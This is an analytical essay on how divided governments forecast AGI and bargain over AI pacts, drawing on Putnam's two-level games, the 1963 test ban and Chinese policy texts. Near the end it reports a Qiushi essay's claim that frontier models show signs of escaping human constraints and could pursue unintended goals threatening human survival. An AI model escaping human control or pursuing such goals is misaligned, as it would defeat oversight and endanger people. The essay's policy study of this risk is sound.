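Fearon's account of private information concerns what one state hides from another. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis, 2021), a draft paper, applies the idea to private information within a state. In the model, the leader of state A knows everything about state B but does not know how strong A is, and relies on an intelligence agency to find out. The agency values victory more than the leader does.

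An example with illustrative numbers shows how this leads to war. A would win a war with a probability of 75 percent if it is strong, 50 percent if it is moderate and 0 percent if it is helpless. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the stake by fighting. A makes one offer, which B can accept or reject. B knows A's strength and accepts any offer at least as good as fighting, so it would settle for 15 percent of the stake if A is strong and 40 percent if A is moderate.

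Suppose the agency values victory at one and a half times the stake. If A is moderate, war is worth 65 to the agency (half of 150, less 10) and the peaceful deal is worth 60, so the agency prefers war and has a reason to report that A is strong. It gives the same report when A is strong. It reports that A is weak only if A is helpless, because it doesn't want to fight a war that A is certain to lose.

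The leader understands all this but still has to make an offer. Suppose that after hearing "strong", the leader thinks A is equally likely to be strong or moderate. Offering B 40 percent leaves A with 60 for certain. If the leader offers 15 percent, B accepts when A is strong, leaving A with 85, and fights when A is moderate, in a war worth 40 to A. The average is 62.5, so the leader makes the lower offer, and half the time B fights. If the agency shared the leader's values, it would report truthfully, the leader would make the right offer and there would be no war.

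Davis calls it implausible that B would know A's strength better than A's own leader does, and assumes it only to show that the problem can arise entirely inside A. The assumption may be more plausible for AI. A president doesn't automatically know how close American companies are to AGI, and a rival with good spies inside those companies might know more. Davis allows private actors, as well as government agencies, to hold the information a leader needs. A company that exaggerated its lead to win a contract could therefore mislead the president just as an agency could, and the president might then demand too much in talks with China.

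Davis speculates that Trump's habit of ignoring intelligence briefings in his first term may have been partly strategic. Many of his senior advisers disagreed with his foreign policy, and a leader in that position has reason to discount what advisers report. But a leader who discounts every report also misses the true ones.

Evidence from real governments suggests that honest advisers can also mislead a leader, because each knows about different things. Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) examines thousands of texts from American deliberations in Cold War crises. Leaders have little time, so they rely on advisers, whose information depends on where they work. Diplomats say more about a rival's politics and military officials more about its forces, and the two kinds of information differ in how uncertain they are. Davis, citing an earlier draft of Schub's paper, gives the example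 of President George W. Bush limiting the State Department's input before the Iraq War, which distorted his administration's view of how stable Iraq would be afterward. A president who heard about AGI only from the Pentagon might likewise learn a lot about Chinese computing power and little about whether Beijing would accept a limit.

Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) examines why leaders set up bad channels of advice. Using data from many countries and case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States, Jost finds that leaders miscalculate less when their agencies have access to them and share information with one another. But a well-informed bureaucracy is better able to punish a leader it dislikes, so leaders who fear their own officials may keep them apart and accept worse advice. Both authors study decisions about crises and war, where a mistake can become obvious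 within weeks, whereas a leader might take ten years to find out that an AGI forecast was poor.

### What the agencies have published about AI

The intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment is the closest thing to a public official estimate on AI. The 2026 edition came out on March 18. It gives AI far more prominence than the previous two editions did, calling it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and noting that armed forces have used it in recent conflicts, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2024 the agencies wrote about AI "moving into its industrial age", and in 2025 they described China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The new edition is also the first with a section devoted to technology, according to Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026).

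The 2026 assessment gives no date for AGI, only China's 2030 target for taking the lead. Tulsi Gabbard's prepared statement for the Senate, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), included that target. The version she delivered, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), called China the most capable competitor but left the target out, so senators who listened without reading heard no year for AI. She may only have been saving time, and she mentioned the target to the House committee the next day.

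The agencies do give dates in other forecasts. The same statement forecasts that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Missiles are easier to define and count than AGI. Classified assessments may go further. At a hearing in May 2026, Senator Slotkin mentioned a recent classified briefing on the AI race with China and said that, as she understood it, China was 6 to 12 months behind (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). This is also a lag, not a date. If both countries keep the same pace, a China that is nine months behind will stay nine months behind whether Americans reach AGI in 2028 or 2045.

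An assessment may also fail to guide the government that publishes it. Kozlowskyj points out that this assessment stresses American leadership in AI and chips while the administration is cutting federal research on technology. He expects the mismatch to weaken the document's influence.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has asked the Pentagon to look further ahead. A 2025 bill proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". By the time the annual defense act became law in December 2025, the committee had been renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but AGI was still part of its job. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

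The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee together. Other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary of defense can add people from elsewhere in the department. The CIA, the State Department, the Treasury and the Commerce Department have no seats, so even a unanimous forecast would be only the Pentagon's.

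The committee has to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI;
- analyze the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, "across multiple time horizons";
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI;
- work out what advanced AI would do to military operations and commanders;
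- draw up a strategy for adopting it, with safeguards and an estimate of the money, people and infrastructure needed;
- develop defenses against an adversary's advanced AI.

The law doesn't require a date for AGI or define the term. The committee could meet its obligations by describing what might happen over two, five and ten years without giving any probabilities. The law also has no rule about recording dissent or stating confidence. If the Navy expected AGI in 2029 and the Army in 2045, readers of the report might never know. The same officials have to forecast AI's progress and say what resources they need to prepare for it, which is the kind of conflict of interest Crawford and Sobel modeled.

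The law set an April 1, 2026, deadline for creating the committee and requires it to meet at least every three months. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to stress the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wrote that many experts predict AI "may soon match or surpass human performance" at various tasks, including AI research (Axios, 2026). "Soon" is at least a view about timing, although Banks attributed it to the experts.

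Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed or had met, though they note that the Pentagon didn't have to announce either. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and by their calculation might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who might satisfy Congress's formal requirements and put off the harder disagreements. When AGI will arrive would be an obvious disagreement to put off.

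The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has to report at almost the same time. Nothing requires the two groups to use the same definition of AGI or to expect it in the same year.

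## What a divided government can agree to

Suppose a rival offers the government with four offices a pact under which both countries would develop AI more slowly and safely until AGI arrives. Each office judges the pact by its own estimate of the chance that AGI arrives in any given year. These estimates still range from 30 percent for the intelligence agencies to 2 percent for the legislature.

The offices that think AGI is close could oppose the pact as easily as support it, even though they have the most immediate reason to worry. The repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues helps to show how they could end up opposing it.

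### When restraint pays

In that version, the countries choose between the baseline and accelerated paces until AGI arrives. If a round lasts a year, the symbols mean the following:

- *A* is what AGI is worth to the country that develops it first, and *B* is what it is worth to the other country.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when the other accelerates. It is less than one half.
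- *c* is the harm that both countries suffer when AGI arrives if either of them has accelerated.
- *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given year, so 1 − *p* is the annual arrival probability.
- *C* is what each country earns per year from ordinary AI progress while both hold back, and *F* is what a country earns per year if it accelerates while the other holds back.

In the simplest case, each country picks a pace and keeps to it. If both hold back, each has an even chance of being first and collects *C* for every year without AGI. The expected number of such years is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is nine if the annual arrival probability is 10 percent. Holding back is therefore worth

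0.5*A* + 0.5*B* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *C*

A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first but causes the harm *c* and earns *F* in the meantime, so accelerating is worth

(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *F*

Holding back is worth more, and neither country has a reason to break the pact, when

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

The first bracket is larger the sooner a country expects AGI. The second bracket is what the country gains when AGI arrives if it has accelerated. The right-hand side is what it gains each year by holding back.

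Giving each office its own value of *p* is an extension of the model, and the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

Suppose being first is worth 80 points more than being second (*A* − *B* = 80), and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 30 percent chance of being first (*x* = 0.3). By accelerating alone, a country raises its own chance from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 16 points. If the harm is 10 points, the country gains a net 6 points when AGI arrives. Holding back earns an extra 0.6 points a year (*C* − *F* = 0.6), perhaps because customers prefer more reliable products. At that rate, it takes ten years to make up the 6 points. An office therefore accepts the pact only if it expects more than ten years without AGI, which means it puts the annual probability of arrival below about 9.1 percent.

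Now suppose the harm is 20 points and holding back loses the country 0.4 points a year (*C* − *F* = −0.4), because customers want the newest systems. A country that accelerates ends up 4 points behind when AGI arrives, but it gains 0.4 points a year until then. The break-even point is again ten years, but the offices swap sides. The table shows how many points better or worse off each office thinks the country would be under the pact.

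| Office | Annual arrival probability | Expected years without AGI | Pact if *c* = 10 and *C* − *F* = 0.6 | Pact if *c* = 20 and *C* − *F* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | 30% | 2.3 | −4.6 | +3.1 |
| Military | 15% | 5.7 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
| Economic ministry | 5% | 19 | +5.4 | −3.6 |
| Legislature | 2% | 49 | +23.4 | −15.6 |

So we can't infer an office's position on the pact from its forecast alone. Its views of the danger and of the returns before AGI matter just as much, and are sometimes enough to determine its position. An office that puts the harm at 20 and thinks restraint gains 0.6 a year accepts the pact whatever date it expects, while one that puts the harm at 10 and thinks restraint loses 0.4 a year always rejects it. The date matters only when the danger and the yearly returns favor opposite decisions.

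Real officials probably disagree about all of these things at once, since the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 differed widely about both the danger and the date. If the intelligence agencies used the first set of numbers and the legislature used the second, both would reject the pact, another case of spurious unanimity.

An official who thinks AGI will never arrive can also have a firm opinion. For that official, *p* is 1 and the left-hand side of the formula is zero, so the pact is worth having if *C* is greater than *F*. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI will arrive eventually and leave the possibility that it never does to later work, but the general in the first delegation would only need an opinion about next year's returns.

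The calculations so far assume that the rival keeps holding back after the other country accelerates, which is hard to believe. Abraham and colleagues also consider a "grim trigger", where both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Whoever cheats then has a head start of only one year. The intelligence agencies see a 30 percent chance of AGI arriving in that year, so with the first set of numbers the head start is worth 4.8 points to them, and the harm of 10 points still follows. Under either set of numbers, all four offices prefer to keep the pact, as long as the countries gain no more each year by racing together than by holding back together.

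In this example, the offices disagree only if they think their country could accelerate without the rival noticing or responding, so better monitoring could bring them to agree without changing anyone's forecast. It would also help with an office that expects the rival to cheat. That office would reject the pact whatever date it forecast, because in every version of the model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too.

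### Whose consent the pact needs

The offices' opinions affect the outcome only if someone needs their consent. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compares international negotiation to a game that leaders play at two tables. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement at the international table, and each side then decides at the domestic table whether to accept it. A country's win-set is the set of agreements it would approve at home, and two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

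Putnam thought the assumption of a unified state was often badly misleading. He suggested treating "state" as a plural noun, as in "the state, they". He cited research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that in half of the international crises they studied, top decision-makers were divided.

A veto player is a person or body whose consent an agreement needs. Some have a formal vote, but Putnam counts anyone who can stop a deal from taking effect. Labor unions, for example, can in effect reject an austerity program that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate with it. Veto players are not limited to democracies. In 1930 the Japanese constitution, as officials then read it, gave the armed forces a special role in approving a naval treaty.

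The payment a rival would have to add to the pact, such as access to advanced chips, depends on which offices hold a veto. Suppose the first set of numbers applies and all four offices value the payment equally. The intelligence agencies would need a payment worth 4.6 points to accept the pact, and the military would need 2.6. The economic ministry would accept the pact even if its own country had to pay up to 5.4 points, and the legislature would accept it even if the country had to pay up to 23.4.

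The legislature's forecast is that of its middle member, but legislators also disagree with each other. Suppose 55 of 100 senators share the 2 percent forecast, 20 agree with the military and 25 agree with the intelligence agencies. If everyone votes, a two-thirds majority is 67 senators, so at least 12 of those who agree with the military have to support the pact.

| Who has to consent | Smallest payment from the rival |
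|---|---|
| A leader who agrees with the intelligence agencies | 4.6 |
| A leader who agrees with the economic ministry | None; would pay the rival up to 5.4 |
| Three of the four offices | 2.6 |
| All four offices | 4.6 |
| A simple majority of the Senate | None; would pay the rival up to 23.4 |
| Two-thirds of the Senate | 2.6 |

Without a payment, the offices split two against two, so the pact has no majority. A leader who decides alone could go either way, and the decision could depend on how the leader combines the four forecasts. The leader would favor the pact using a linear pool with equal weights but reject it using a logarithmic pool.

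The American president usually needs the Senate's consent too, so the payment must satisfy whichever of the two demands more. If the president agrees with the economic ministry, the Senate's two-thirds rule raises the minimum payment to 2.6. The rule makes no difference if the president agrees with the intelligence agencies, because any pact that satisfied the president would already have enough votes. Presidents can make many agreements without a treaty vote, but Congress can still refuse to fund them.

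Which veto players a country has may also affect what a rival offers. Krainin and Ramsay (2018), in *Dyadic Conflict*, model states that bargain over public goods, which benefit everyone, and private goods, which go only to an elite. A rival can often win over a small elite with private goods, but if the median voter decides, it has to offer something that benefits the whole population. In talks on AI, the rival might offer a profitable data-center contract to a ruler's friends in the first case, and a credible promise not to attack the country's networks in the second. The theory predicts that more private goods make conflict more likely between two oligarchies but less likely between an oligarchy and a democracy. Krainin and Ramsay found preliminary support for some of these predictions in data on territorial disputes.

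### The advantage of having tied hands

A government that finds it hard to approve an agreement may get better terms. The strategist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and Putnam builds on it. If a negotiator plainly can't make a concession, the other side must either make one or go without an agreement.

Suppose the rival would concede at most 4 points for the pact, and the two negotiators always settle halfway between their limits. If a leader who agrees with the economic ministry decides alone, the limits are −5.4 and 4, so the leader's country concedes 0.7 points to the rival. If two-thirds of the Senate must consent, the limits are 2.6 and 4, so the rival concedes 3.3 points, and the leader gains 4 points from needing the Senate's consent. But if all four offices must consent, they need at least 4.6 points, which is more than the rival will concede, so there is no pact.

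American officials used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s. The secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter wrote to Panama's leader that further American concessions would put the vote at risk.

The tactic works only if the other side believes it. A democratic leader can claim more credibly than a dictator that parliament would never agree, but the claim may also make the rival wonder whether any deal would pass. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government breaks a promise because it can't get approval at home, and a rival who fears this will want more in return for signing. The ideal is to convince the other side that the deal on the table will certainly pass and that one slightly better for them will not. Carter did something like this in 1978, when he persuaded the German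 chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that he could not end oil price controls immediately but could by 1981.

Leaders who stir up opposition at home to strengthen their negotiating position may also be unable to calm it later. A president who told the public that AGI was two years away and that China was about to win might get a better offer from Beijing, but the Senate might then take the warning seriously and reject any limits.

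### When division makes agreement easier

In the example so far, every office prefers a bigger payment, and the offices differ only about how bad having no pact would be. Putnam observes that division makes agreement harder in such cases, because the hawks can always say the negotiator should have gotten more. But when people at home want different things from an agreement, division can increase the number of deals that would pass.

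Suppose 45 percent of a legislature expects AGI soon and wants a pact for 2027 through 2031, but would rather have no pact than one that starts in 2035. Another 45 percent expects AGI later and wants the 2035 pact, but would rather have no pact than the early one. The remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each pact would beat having no pact by 55 percent to 45, so the negotiators have two to choose from. If 90 percent of the legislature agreed with the first group, only the early pact could pass.

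The percentages are Putnam's, applied here to AI timelines, and the result depends on majority rule. If approval required a two-thirds majority, neither pact could pass in the divided legislature, while the early pact would still pass easily in the more united one. A divided government therefore has more freedom to make a deal if a simple majority is enough, but may have none if it needs two-thirds.

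Putnam's main evidence that division can help is the 1978 Bonn summit of leading economies. Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what foreigners were asking for but could not get it adopted alone. American negotiators sometimes invited other countries to press the United States harder on oil imports. One Japanese finance official attributed his country's shift to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics".

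Officials in Washington who want mandatory tests of new AI models might similarly welcome a Chinese demand for them, and Chinese officials with the same worries might welcome an American one. Each group could then present a policy it already wanted to people at home as a concession needed to get a deal. But the Bonn governments were allies that expected to meet again the next year. The United States and China are military rivals, so an official in either country whose views match the other side's demands risks looking disloyal.

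### Paying the dissenters

A side payment is something given outside the main terms of a deal to win a party's support. It can come from the rival, like the chips above, or from within the government. The Carter administration offered wavering senators public works projects, among other things, during the vote on the Panama Canal. Putnam advises negotiators to judge such a payment by the votes it gains rather than its value to the country as a whole, and a concession to a senator who already supports the treaty gains no votes.

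With the first set of numbers, the economic ministry and the legislature expect the country to gain 5.4 and 23.4 points from the pact, respectively, while the other two offices expect it to lose 4.6 and 2.6. If these were the offices' own gains and losses, the winners could compensate the losers and have plenty left over. But the winners expect their gains to build up over decades, and the gains will come only if their forecasts are right, so a legislature that paid the intelligence agencies today would be spending money it didn't yet have.

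Disagreement about dates also makes some conditional payments look cheap to the side making them. The legislature could promise the intelligence agencies 5.5 points' worth of emergency funding if AGI arrives within five years. The agencies think the chance of that is 83 percent, so the promise is worth about 4.6 points to them, which is what they need. The legislature puts the chance at 10 percent, so it expects the promise to cost about half a point. Both sides think the bargain is good, although at least one has the odds wrong. The agencies also have to trust a future legislature to pay.

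Davis (2021), in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, studies when such payments can prevent a war that some people at home would profit from. Because peace leaves more to share out, a government that can move money between groups at no cost can choose peace and give the pro-war group more than it would have gained from war. How much more influence that group has than everyone else matters only if some of the money is lost in the transfer.

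Davis compares such a transfer to carrying water in a leaky bucket. The leak could be the cost of collecting a tax, or the political embarrassment of taking money from soldiers and giving it to defense contractors. In Davis's model, a government adds up the welfare of two groups, with a weight α on the group that benefits from war. Each extra unit of money is worth less to a group the more it already has. War can be the result, even when nobody has secrets and everyone keeps their promises, but only if

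log θ<sub>1</sub> − α log θ<sub>2</sub> > 0

Here θ<sub>1</sub> is the fraction of money that arrives when the government takes it from war's winners, and θ<sub>2</sub> is the same fraction for peace's winners. With no leaks, both are 1, the left-hand side is zero and there is no war. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the left-hand side must also exceed what war wastes.

The same reasoning applies to a pact on AI, with racing in place of war. Suppose racing would bring 80 points, all to the military and its suppliers, while a pact would bring 100, all to the civilian economy. The government gives the military's welfare twice as much weight as civilians'. If nothing is lost in transfers, it would sign the pact and give the military 67 points, compared with 53 after racing. But suppose 60 percent of every transfer is lost. The military would then get 27 points and civilians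 33 under the pact, compared with 53 and 11 after racing. Because the government gives more weight to the military's welfare, it would choose to race.

Some leaks make peace more likely. A government has less reason to fight for war profits if it can't easily take money from those who earn them and share it with others. So it matters where the leaks are as well as how large they are. If a pact's main winners were a few profitable companies, a government could fairly easily tax them to compensate the losers, but if the winners were millions of people whose risk of disaster fell slightly, it would have little to tax.

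Money also can't answer every objection. A larger budget may satisfy a general who wants one, but it won't change the mind of a general who believes the pact will lose the country a war, unless the money pays for something that makes losing less likely.

### The Joint Chiefs and the test ban of 1963

President Kennedy faced objections of this second kind when he negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He knew before the talks began that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might block it. On July 9, 1963, he discussed their opposition and the coming debate in Congress with his vice president, his defense secretary and the chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, according to the JFK Library (2007), which released a recording of the meeting.

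The chiefs put their objections in writing a week later, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). They thought the Soviet Union probably knew more than the United States about very large bombs and missile defense, and that a ban would preserve this lead. They also thought the Soviets could cheat, because a small test high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere might go unnoticed, or at least unproven. Even with good evidence, the United States might find it hard to withdraw, because its own experts would have to agree and friendly countries would urge it to overlook the violation.

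The chiefs concluded that the treaty would be "militarily disadvantageous", though they couldn't say by how much, and that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. Weighing those considerations was the president's job, so this conclusion left the president room to support the treaty. The chiefs also listed what they would want from any such treaty, including continued underground tests and an easy way to withdraw.

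Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. While they worked, senior officials in Washington met to plan how to handle Congress. According to the *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) of that meeting, one participant accepted a withdrawal clause with 60 to 90 days' notice and preferred a shorter period to a longer one. The final treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice.

By August 12 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed their position. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* (1963), they said they had set aside their earlier positions and looked at this treaty afresh. The State Department's *August 1963*, a list of documents from that month, sums up the result as "notes concerns, but supports Treaty ratification".

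In September the Senate leaders of both parties asked Kennedy to reassure their colleagues. Kennedy (1963) gave eight assurances in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*. Four of them match concerns in the chiefs' July memorandum and correspond to what became known as the treaty's safeguards.

| The chiefs' concern in July | Kennedy's promise in September |
|---|---|
| Underground tests must continue fast enough for nuclear technology to advance | A vigorous underground program, with the money and staff it needs |
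| The country must be ready to test in the atmosphere again | Readiness to resume, and the right to do so at once if the Soviets break the treaty |
| Secret Soviet tests would be hard to detect and prove | More and better detection equipment |
| The weapons laboratories must stay active and keep their scientists | Strong laboratories and a vigorous weapons program |

The other assurances dealt with the use of nuclear weapons in war, Soviet troops in Cuba, the status of East Germany and peaceful nuclear explosions. The one about war was a response to a suggestion from former President Eisenhower. The Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* shows that when the subject came up on the Senate floor, Senator Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, pointed to Kennedy's letter.

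Two powerful members of the Armed Services Committee, Senators Russell and Stennis, still opposed the treaty, mainly on military grounds. In a newsletter at the time, the Federation of American Scientists judged that they had spoken up too late to sway many votes, and considered the support of the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, very important. On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. It needed a two-thirds majority, or 66 votes, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had switched sides.

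Kennedy did not have to persuade the chiefs that the Soviets would comply with the treaty. A promise to stay ready to resume testing is most valuable to someone who expects cheating, but someone who doesn't can still accept it as a modest precaution. The emergency funding that the legislature could promise the intelligence agencies is similar in this respect. The case doesn't prove that the safeguards changed the chiefs' minds, though. The chiefs served under a president who badly wanted the treaty, and loyalty or pressure may have influenced them just as much.

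The safeguards also had a drawback, since the weapons program continued underground. A later treaty would have banned underground tests too, so its supporters could not offer the military the same compromise. The Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Much else had changed in the decades between the two votes, so their different outcomes are only weak evidence of what the safeguards achieved.

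Similar safeguards for an AI pact might include generous funding for permitted research, better intelligence on the rival's data centers, and a team ready to restart large training runs within weeks. These could win over an office that expects the rival to cheat. But the restart team would worry the rival, and if both sides had one, a broken pact could turn into a race almost immediately.

### Carrying out a deal that some offices reject

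Offices that lost the argument over a pact still have to help carry it out. The military might run some of the laboratories that the pact restricts, and the intelligence agencies might decide what foreign inspectors can see. An official who thinks the pact is a mistake could delay an inspection or label a forbidden training run a safety test. The country would then be violating the pact even though no leader had decided to cheat.

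Suppose a military laboratory would gain 5 points by secretly training a forbidden system and lose 2 points hiding it. The government can deter the laboratory with an expected penalty of more than 3 points. If each point of penalty requires one point's worth of government auditors and inspectors, enforcement takes about 3 points. The government will enforce the ban if a violation would do the government 4 points of damage, for instance by ruining its reputation for keeping its word.

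In a government whose agencies are harder to supervise, each point of penalty might take two points to impose. Enforcement would then take 6 points, and the government would do better to let the violation happen. But suppose the violation would also do 5 points of damage to the rival. The two countries together would lose 9 points, so spending 6 to prevent it is still worthwhile. If the rival contributes between 2 and 5 points, both are better off. The larger the rival's share of the damage, the less the government will do without help.

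A rival that won't contribute can tolerate small violations or give up on the pact, or it might even use force to solve the problem. In March 1916 the Mexican revolutionary Pancho Villa raided Columbus, New Mexico. Mexico's president, Venustiano Carranza, had not ordered the raid, but he was fighting several rebel armies and could not prevent another. American troops crossed the border within days to break up Villa's forces, and President Wilson did not decide to withdraw them until January 1917, after the attacks had stopped.

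A dissenting army can also drag its own government into a war. In 1931 officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a railway in Manchuria, began conquering the region without permission from Tokyo. A foreign government relying on the Japanese cabinet's views would have misjudged what Japan was about to do.

Harsh terms make enforcement harder, because an office that loses more under a pact has more to gain by breaking it. A negotiator who uses a difficult Senate to extract concessions from a weak rival may therefore win terms that the rival's own agencies won't respect. West Germany took the opposite approach in 1990, when it needed the Soviet army to leave East Germany. The Soviet leadership was willing to withdraw, but nobody could be sure that several hundred thousand poorly housed soldiers, whose savings were in a collapsing currency, would leave peacefully. West Germany let them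 exchange those savings for West German marks at two to one. It also paid about a billion marks toward the troops' upkeep for the rest of the year and promised 12 billion more, mainly for housing in the Soviet Union. A country that wanted an AI pact to last might similarly offer to help pay for new work for the engineers whose projects the pact would end.

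## How a rival reads a divided government

An American president who wants China to sign and keep an AI pact needs some idea of what Chinese leaders expect from AI. Those leaders hear from several parts of their own government, including a planning agency, the armed forces, and ministries for industry, science and state security. Several of these bodies have published target years for growth, adoption or military strength, which a reader in Washington could easily mistake for AI timelines.

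### What Chinese institutions have said

Xi Jinping's own statements have the most authority. In April 2025 he spoke at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the state media summary. In it, Xi calls for China to achieve superiority in AI, make better chips and software of its own, and use AI to speed up science. He also calls for new laws and for systems to monitor risks.

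Xi Jinping sounded more worried about AI in 2026. On July 8 he told Chinese scientists that it was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Later that month, in his first in-person address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control". He didn't say how far AI would advance by any particular year.

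*如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou, 2026) describes a briefing held on November 3, 2026 by China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. One official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster AI legislation, safety standards for the whole life of a system, and regular reviews to remove outdated rules. Wang also promised closer monitoring of job losses and help for people who become emotionally dependent on AI. Another official, Ren Zhongbao, expected the output of "emerging pillar industries" to double to more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the end of the current five-year plan.

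Doubling in five years means growth of about 15 percent a year. That is fast, but a planner who was sure of AGI by 2028 might well have forecast more. The same figure would suit a planner who had never considered AGI, and China's planners work in five-year periods whatever they think of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, which would be sensible targets with or without AGI. The industry ministry's plan for AI in manufacturing also has targets for 2027.

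The science ministry's best-known contribution concerns control. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, traces the standard phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" to a 2021 document by the ministry's expert committee. Safety officials have since become more specific. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, identifies loss of control as a risk, according to an interview by Zhang (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*

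China's security agencies have given little indication of when they expect AGI. The Ministry of State Security has warned the public about poisoned training data, which is a problem with systems already in use. The armed forces have modernization goals for 2027, 2035 and the middle of the century, but Chinese leaders set all three before ChatGPT existed. An American analyst would be wrong to take the 2027 goal as a sign that the Chinese military expects AGI that year.

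The most striking text appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that in an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress, AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival, but gave no date for this. Qing's proposals are much milder than the warning. Because trust between the great powers is low, Qing would begin with cooperation on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion within two years would probably want to begin elsewhere, though they might also think nothing more ambitious was possible.

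### How specialists weigh the texts

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers the *Qiushi* essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. The translation is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026). So the editors evidently stood by the warning, but that doesn't show that the Politburo agrees with it.

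Sheehan separates standard phrases from new ones when he reads a speech. A phrase is evidence of what leaders believe only if they would have been less likely to use it if they believed something else. Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be "controllable", so another use of the word reveals little. In the 2010s the word also referred loosely to state control over the technology, and officials only later used it explicitly for human control over AI. "Loss of control" can mean either that people can no longer control AI or that a factory's automated equipment has malfunctioned.

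Xi's closing remarks in Shanghai impressed Sheehan more, because the language was stronger than usual and much of the rest of the speech was a sales pitch to developing countries and foreign businesses. Xi quoted an old saying that wise people adapt to changes, which Sheehan tentatively read as a hint that policy could change if the technology did. A leader could want that flexibility because he expected AGI soon or because he had no idea when to expect it.

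Other specialists also disagree about how much has changed. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati writes that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but she is not sure that Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the way the international AI safety community does. Xiaomeng Lu sees a real change. She argues that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant concern while their own models lagged, and that they pay it more attention now that their own models are approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

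On Lu's account, Chinese officials could start talking more about danger without changing their timelines. They might have expected AGI in 2035 all along but seen little reason to discuss its risks while American companies were certain to build it first.

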